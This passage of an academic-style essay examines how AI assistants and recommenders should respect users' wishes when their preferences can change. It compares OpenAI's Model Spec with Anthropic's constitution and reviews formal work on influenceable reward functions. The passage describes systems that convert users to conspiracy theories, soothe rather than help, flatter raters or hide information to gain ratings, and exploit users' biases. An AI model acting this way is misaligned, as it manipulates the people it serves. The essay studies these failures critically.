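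That promise gives the judgement of OpenAI's staff priority over users' approval in some cases. Few people would object here, because hardly anyone, on reflection, wants a chatbot to encourage them to act on impulse. It would be harder to justify overruling users who just like a warmer tone, since an expert's unease is also only a reaction, and it is the user who would have to use a chatbot they find cold.

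### The companies' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their assistants should treat people's wishes. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which it explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote for its Claude models. Anthropic also uses the document in training.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
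|---|---|---|
| Immediate wishes | Follow the letter and spirit of the user's instructions, within fixed limits | Work out what she is asking for without reading her too literally or too liberally |
| Long-term interests | Aim for her benefit, and not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit her | Give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic |
| What she would endorse on reflection | Leave most defaults for her to change | Accept her reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection |

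Both sets of rules reject sycophancy and the pursuit of attention for its own sake, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer asks for a bug fix that Claude disagrees with, Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concerns and then do as she asks.

The rules differ mainly in how they handle a conflict. The Model Spec relies on a *chain of command*, which ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's hard limits come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Users can override many of the remaining defaults, but they have to ask explicitly for a less objective assistant. OpenAI says it values people's autonomy, and that if its models followed only the instructions they assessed as good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone. OpenAI wrote of an earlier version of the Model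 Spec that its models should help users "make their own best decisions".

Suppose a woman tells an assistant in January that she wants to learn Spanish, then asks it every working day to translate her emails. Ranking instructions by who gave them doesn't resolve this conflict, because she gave both. If the assistant follows her latest message, she gets a translation every day and learns little Spanish. If it tries to infer what she wants beyond her literal words, it has to decide whether the goal she stated in January or today's request is the better guide.

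Anthropic's rules address her case more directly. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case relying on Claude is acceptable. But Anthropic treats it differently if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities. Claude might therefore translate the email and point out a useful phrase, or ask whether she would like to try a first draft. Either response respects what she wants on reflection and still helps with her request.

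Each approach makes a normative assumption. OpenAI assumes that a user's explicit requests, within the limits, are usually the best guide to what benefits her. This is plausible when she knows what she wants, but less so when she is writing a furious email at midnight. OpenAI's commitment on time also requires somebody to judge which time on the site is beneficial, which users rarely specify in their instructions.

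Anthropic assumes that a model can judge, often from a single conversation, what a person would endorse on reflection. The constitution doesn't set the conditions for that reflection the way Brandt or Rawls did. To avoid imposing one idea of what is good for people, Anthropic wants Claude to draw on humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. For example, people generally see flattery and manipulation as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful. This guidance is sensible for ordinary cases, but a community's accumulated wisdom can be wrong, as it was among Huck Finn's neighbours, whose morality required him to turn Jim in.

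### What a test of compliance can check

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 of the Spec's clauses. The model being tested writes a response to each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking then scores each response five times from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short marking guide, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Researchers checked the guides against hand-labelled responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

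Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because the test gives every conversation the same weight, serious or trivial. Some of the improvement reflects changes to the Model Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe find it more useful to compare models on particular sections of the Spec.

Such a test takes the rules as its standard, so it can't check whether following them benefits users. In one of their examples, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, whatever happens. A user who is writing a love poem asks for three haiku to choose from. Under the marking guide, the model complies only if it replies with one. The chain of command requires this result, and there may be a good commercial reason for it, but the user gets less than she asked for. A model could score 100% on the test while serving her badly.

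The conversations are also too short to reveal a conflict like the Spanish learner's, which only appears over months. Anthropic says that it will report, in the documents it publishes about its models, where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution. Such reports can show whether Claude tries to identify what people would endorse on reflection, but somebody has to ask those people to find out whether it succeeds.

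Researchers could check the choice by randomly assigning users to one of two assistants. One would do what users asked, and the other would also act on its best guess about what they would endorse. After six months, both groups would look through a sample of their old conversations and say which answers they were glad to have had. If the second group was much happier with its answers, that would support Anthropic's assumption, and if it was less happy, OpenAI's approach would look safer. The researchers would have to assume that users are good judges of the help they received when they look back on it, but users may approve of relying on an assistant partly because they have become used to it over the six months.

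## Allowing for the system's own influence

The video app can change what its user approves of, just as an assistant can. Suppose that after a year the user still keeps watching on 24 nights out of 30 but no longer says on Sundays that she regrets it. Her behaviour and her judgement now agree, so even a cautious designer who acts only when they do would have the app play the next clip. But her choices and answers would be the same whether she had found out that she needs less sleep than she thought or the app had shown her a year of clips about successful people who sleep five hours a night.

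*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but content. She would now endorse the help she received, though it might have horrified her at the start.

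A change in behaviour can also change a person's judgement. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. An app that keeps someone watching through autoplay may therefore also change what she says on Sunday. Even asking people what they prefer can influence them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to deliberately influence people so that the preferences they express fit the model an algorithm assumes. This may help the algorithm learn, but a good fit is then no longer independent evidence that the model was right about people.

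### Reward functions that change

In Carroll and colleagues' framework, a person has a cognitive state θ at each step, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores everything the system might do. The system's actions affect both the outside world and the person's next cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues assume the designer already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so more data would not remove the difficulties they find.

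In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. These are the rewards:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want to see the theories and the conspiracy theorist does, and each wants this to stay true even if he changes his mind about whether to believe them.

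Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing the theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but showing the theories scores higher over three (100 to 30). A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

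Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that the person cannot reverse. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, because the reward lost in changing the person is lost early and the gain keeps growing.

Making the system plan over a shorter period does not reliably prevent this. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

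### Whose preferences to count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment, which differ in whose preferences they count. The table applies them to Bob over three or more steps, and to Derek, whose case is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could encourage him to become one, but he would dislike the life once he was living it.

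| Definition | Whose preferences count | What the system does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self's, at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The last self's, looking back | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The first self's | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those of the selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a poet |
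| Constrained real-time reward | The current self's, but the system must not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The current self's, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designer picks | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every self he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

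Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. Even over a single step, showing Bob the theories scores 100 by the preferences they give him, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer, since a chatbot can get a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Initial reward looks safer because the system gains nothing by changing the standard used to score it. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer measures his preferences, the system will keep him one, and bring him back if he starts to doubt. Measuring again later may not help, because by then Bob will ask for more of the same. The problem in Derek's case is different, because the system satisfies his initial ambitions by turning him into someone who dislikes his life.

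Under unambiguous desirability, a system may act only if every self the person could become likes the result at least as much as if the system had done nothing. Suppose it shows Bob conspiracy theories in k of H steps. Natural Bob scores this at 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k. He scores inaction at 10H, so his preferences alone rule out showing even one conspiracy theory.

That seems right for Bob, but the same rule also blocks help that people would later welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's two states the same rewards as Bob's, so the rule forbids the nudge.

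Any formula that uses only these numbers has to treat Diana and Bob alike. Someone who would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana is relying on information that isn't in the numbers. A critic could reply that better measurement would show that natural Bob objects more strongly than tired Diana. But that comparison requires a common scale for the feelings of different selves, and Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether there is one.

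They conclude that all eight definitions either lead to unwanted influence or forbid too much. Their evidence is a few invented cases with rewards they chose themselves, which show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right self, but he has to choose between Bob's two selves before he can apply the formula.

The cautious definitions also require an account of what it means for the system to do nothing, but a feed always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

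### When help counts as overriding

Armstrong and Mindermann describe influence without letting the person's reward function change. They add a switch to every situation. When it is off, she acts normally, and when it is on, the system has made her pursue some other goal. Her policy covers both settings, because it includes what she would do if somebody manipulated her. Her behaviour with the switch on could mean that she now wants something else, or that she wants what she always wanted and the system has made her act against it.

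They use regret to define the second case. An action by the system *overrides* her reward function R if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret under R. They measure regret against the best action available to the system. A company that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they love the product is using the first reading. The definition lets a designer say instead that the adverts overrode what the buyers wanted.

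Suppose R assigns 1 to each night the video user stops at thirty minutes, and the system has four options for the next 30 nights. The numbers of nights are invented, except for the six on which she already stops.

| What the system does | Nights she stops | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the feed irresistible | 0 | 30 |
| Leaves her alone | 6 | 24 |
| Reminds her of her plan | 15 | 15 |
| Alters her mind so that she always stops | 30 | 0 |

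The definition rightly counts against the irresistible feed, but it also counts against leaving her alone and against the reminder, which helps her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their measure has no natural zero, so a system that fails to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. By the same measure, nothing counts against altering her mind. If the system could no longer do that, the reminder would be its best option and the reminder's regret would fall from 15 to 0, although its effect on her would be exactly the same.

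A designer could instead compare each option with leaving her alone. The reminder would then count as an improvement of nine nights, but altering her mind would count as an improvement of 24. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", the obvious reasons to object to altering her mind. They accept that a system that served an irrational person's reward function as well as possible would take control away from her.

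Being rational wouldn't fully protect her either. Suppose her life scores 0.2 a day by her own standard, which is the best she can do. The system could change her so that she pursues something easy and scores 1 by the new standard, while her score by the old one slips to 0.195. If the system assigns even a 1% probability to the new standard being what she really wants after the change, her expected score is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.195, or about 0.203. The system changes her because this is more than 0.2.

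The definition also takes R as given. If R favoured continuing, the irresistible feed would involve no regret and the reminder would be an intrusion. A designer therefore can't use the definition to find out what the user wants, only to check whether a system has overridden what he already believes she wants.

### Exploiting what behaviour reveals

A system can take advantage of someone without changing her. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that an algorithm that learns to predict behaviour learns people's weaknesses along with their values, because both affect what people do. To achieve its objective, an algorithm that had learned only someone's values would have to offer her something she values, while one that had learned only her weaknesses would have to exploit them.

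They illustrate this with a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. D_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and D_p how far it is from the tricks she is most susceptible to. The model then assumes

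P(watches to the end) = exp(−D_R² − D_p²)

Benefit of watching = 10 − 100D_R²

Whatever else a user could be doing is worth 0. A recommender that had full information about users and maximised completed views got them to finish about 77% of videos, but their average benefit was about −2.4. One that picked the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46%, with an average benefit of about 3. Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that maximised views but started with less information. The one that started with only users' preferences did the least harm at first, and the one that started with only their irrationalities did the most. As they learned from what people watched, both moved towards the result of the fully informed one.

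The harm depends partly on how the features are sorted, and somebody has to make that decision, the hardest one, before the model starts. D_p does not appear in the formula for benefit, so the model assumes that a well-matched trick is worth nothing to the user. But some people love cliff-hangers, and if Gorman and Armstrong had listed them as a preference, some of what the model counts as exploitation would have been good service.

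The negative sign also depends on the assumptions. If the formula used 15 instead of 10, the result would be positive even for users of the fully informed recommender. They would still do worse than users of the recommender that picks what its users like best, but this follows from what the two recommenders maximise.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. Their simulation supports this only for the early period, since the recommenders eventually perform about equally well whatever they knew at the start. In another version, the recommender learned one of the user's ten characteristics each time she rejected a video, and it soon performed about as well as the fully informed one. Withholding knowledge of biases from a system that maximises views therefore protects users only briefly, and changing what it maximises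 does much more. A system that tries to help may also need that knowledge. For example, an app can't sensibly offer a lock at noon unless its designer knows that people's plans weaken at night.

The general worry doesn't depend on the model. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment on recommenders that found "negative engagement", meaning clicks by people who were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would make it harder for them to find it, even if the system had no concept of a weakness.

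### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran propose that designers stop treating alignment as satisfying whatever preferences people have when measured. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. All the layers change, partly through contact with technology, so the two want designers to govern the change. A system would still try to increase a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that meet five constraints. The right-hand column of the table applies each constraint to the video app.

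| Constraint | What it requires | How the app could meet it and still serve her badly |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between layers of preference | Persuade her to stop caring about sleep |
| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction when she looks back at the end | Change her until she approves |
| Bounded influence | Preferences close to those she would have had under a baseline policy | Use a baseline under which she already watches all night |
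| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in the factual errors that shape her preferences | Show her only true stories that favour staying up |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More effort to keep her options open when the system is less sure what she wants | Overestimate how sure it is |

The constraints are stronger together than they look individually. Persuading her not to care about sleep would reduce her inner conflict and regrets, but it would also move her preferences far from the baseline. The fourth constraint also distinguishes two cases that Carroll and colleagues' numbers could not. Showing Bob conspiracy theories would probably break it, since most of them are false, while nudging Diana to exercise need not mislead her.

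The approach therefore relies heavily on bounded influence, which measures how far someone's preferences have moved but not whether the move was good for her. It adds up the gap between her preferences and the baseline at every step and limits the total. Suppose a documentary permanently moves her preferences by 0.1. After 100 days, it has added 10 to the total, as much as a craze that moved them by 1 for ten days. A lesson can therefore exceed the limit simply because she remembers it.

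The choice of baseline matters just as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is useful against manipulation but inadequate where a person's situation already involves addiction or discrimination. If the user's late nights are an addiction, this baseline would limit how much the app could help her overcome it.

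Kanwal and Tran offer a framework without experiments, and they don't specify the distance measures or limits. They acknowledge that once a model includes preference change, it needs further normative commitments about which changes count as improvements.

### Which changes are legitimate

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Freezing people's preferences at the start would prevent legitimate changes. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, a system that stays aligned with people's historical preferences becomes steadily more misaligned as society changes.

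Asking people afterwards whether they approve is not enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, sets out when a change of values counts as distortion. It makes an exception for a user who reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. The first two conditions concern how she changed, and a researcher can look for signs of them in the conversation. The third relies on her own judgement after the conversation has changed her. Bob would meet it easily, because a conspiracy theorist's new beliefs feel like his own.

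Other proposals judge a change by the means that produced it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a rule that allows influence through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, but not through emotional manipulation or exploiting cognitive biases. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which is used to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry, which it presents as a way to change someone's view while preserving their autonomy. By these standards, the clips about successful short sleepers are suspect if the app chose them to keep her watching, even if she is now content.

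The system can't meet a standard based on means just by changing what the person endorses. But such a standard can exclude too much. A designer who accepted only changes that came from argument would discard Huck's respect for Jim, which grew out of their weeks together on the raft. People also acquire a taste for jazz, or come to love a child, mostly through experience. If "demonstration" is broad enough to include these experiences, it may also include a year of watching autoplayed videos.

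The standard can also permit too much, because a system can mislead someone using only true statements. An app could do this by choosing whether to show a user her sleep chart or her favourite clips.

Designers also need to know how a change came about before deciding how an algorithm should treat it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests giving different weights to a person's answers when her moral preferences have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when her answers only fluctuate. The answers alone don't show which has happened. If she cares less about sleep in December than in June, the designer has to know what she saw and did in between.

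Developers can at least test whether a system respects a value that they find odd. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) simulates users who hold a highly unconventional value, such as a concern for palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional benefit such as money. The test checks whether the assistant helps them act on the value or steers them towards the conventional benefit. Because the test uses the stated value as its baseline, it can detect steering, but it can't show whether questioning the value would have left the user better off.

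Designers can also protect some evidence from the system's influence. The video platform could record what people want before they first use a new feature, withhold the feature from a random group, and ask people again after a month away. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which people randomly assigned to give up Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The comparison is good evidence that Facebook had been influencing them. It doesn't prove that they were wiser without it, since someone who values following politics might be happier away from the news and still want to go back.

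The platform could also ask the user at the start to list the changes she would welcome. She might like the app to broaden her taste in films but not to make her care less about sleep. This gives a lot of authority to what she wanted at the start, as Alice's original instructions did, so she would need a way to revise the list. If she can revise it at minute thirty, the app can influence the revision. Making her spend a few weeks away from the app first would make her revision less likely to reflect that influence, but it would also delay her from recording a real change of mind.
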